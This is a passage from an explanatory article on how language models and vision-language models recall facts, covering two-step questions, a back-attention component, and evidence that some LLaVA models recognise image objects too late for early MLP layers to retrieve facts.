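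When the model wrongly favoured "Maria", the last token was drawing more heavily on late-layer vectors at "mother". These vectors point strongly towards "Maria" because they are the same ones that would answer "Mozart's mother is". They arrive around layer 28 of 32, and the few remaining layers use them to raise "Leopold", but the vectors raise "Maria" even more. This agrees only partly with Biran and colleagues. The late layers hold some of the knowledge needed for the next step, but its effect is too weak to outweigh that of the bridging entity, "Maria".

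Yu and colleagues then added a component they call back attention. After a normal pass, a low layer attends to vectors from higher layers, and the model runs again with the result added to that layer's input. With $x^{\text{low}}$ for the low-layer vectors and $x^{\text{high}}$ for the higher ones, stacked as rows, it computes

$$B = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{x^{\text{low}} W_Q\,(x^{\text{high}} W_K)^T}{\sqrt{d'}}\right) x^{\text{high}}\, W_V W_O$$

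where $d'$ is the width of the queries and keys. They added this to layer 6 of four pretrained models and trained only the new parameters. Accuracy on two-step questions rose from 11.5% to 47.8% in Llama 3 8B and from 8.8% to 40.1% in Mistral 7B. For the Mozart question, the new component sent vectors from layers 27–30 at "mother" to layer 6 at the last token, which is what the explanation predicts.

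Some of the improvement probably comes from training on the task, and some may come from the additional pass through the model. A fairer comparison would train a similar number of new parameters without letting low layers read from high ones. In a separate, more controlled experiment, models learned addition from scratch. A one-layer transformer reached 83.8% accuracy without back attention and 93.8% with it, while a two-layer transformer reached 92.5%. But this experiment tests the value of extra depth in arithmetic, which differs considerably from recalling facts about people.

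The deeper alternative paths may also help the model answer two-step questions. In Llama 3.1 8B, these paths end at about layer 14, and by then a model may have identified the bridging entity. If the paths can load facts at that depth, the model could use them for the second step. This is a guess, because Hochman and colleagues tested only single facts.

### Recall from images

A similar problem arises in vision-language models when a question refers to a picture. Many of these models consist of an image encoder attached to a language model already trained on text. If the picture shows a glacier and the question asks which country it is in, the language model has to recognise the glacier before it can recall anything about it.

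*Too Late to Recall* tested 14 vision-language models on 1,000 factual questions each. It counted only questions for which the model had correctly identified the object in the image, and compared the answers with those of a text model given the object's name. This was the text model that the vision-language model was built on, where a separate one existed. Eleven of the 14 did worse with images.

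| Vision-language model | With the name in text | With the image |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-MORE-8B | 41% | 23% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 30% | 19% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 44% | 28% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30% | 28% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 40% | 40% |

The researchers propose that the three LLaVA models recognise the object too late. Their image vectors don't resemble word vectors when they enter the language model, so the early MLP layers have no usable name to process. Linear probes could identify the object reliably only from the middle or late layers of these models, but from the start in Gemma and Qwen. But the probes read the vectors at the question's tokens, so a late result could also mean that the information reaches those tokens late.

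A gradient-based version of activation patching supports the proposal. When given images, Gemma and Qwen relied on early layers at the subject and later layers at the last token, as text models do. In the LLaVA models, only the later site was active. The models answered these questions correctly, so LLaVA can evidently recall some facts without the early stage, though less reliably.

For each LLaVA model, the researchers then took 100 questions that it got wrong and its text model got right. They saved the early MLP outputs that the text model produced while reading the name, and inserted them into the LLaVA model at image or other prompt tokens. On average, this recovered 35% of the lost accuracy. Inserting the same outputs at random positions recovered 16%, and back-patching recovered 13%.

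The 35% result shows that the early MLP outputs matter, but the comparison with random positions makes the method look somewhat better than it is, because the researchers chose each position by estimating where the insertion would most favour the text model's answer. The inserted outputs also come from a model that has read the name and may already contain the answer, so they don't show that LLaVA's own layers could have retrieved it. If timing were the only problem, back-patching should have worked better, because it gives the early layers another pass. Its weak result suggests that the format of the image vectors is also part of the problem.

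Most of the models improved when they reasoned in writing before answering, usually by more than the text models did. Pixtral-Large-124B rose from 56% to 71%, almost level with its text model at 72%. LLaVA-1.5-13B rose from 28% to 37%, while LLaVA-1.5-7B fell by one point. Once a model has written "Perito Moreno Glacier", the name is in the prompt as ordinary tokens, and the early layers can process it like any other text.
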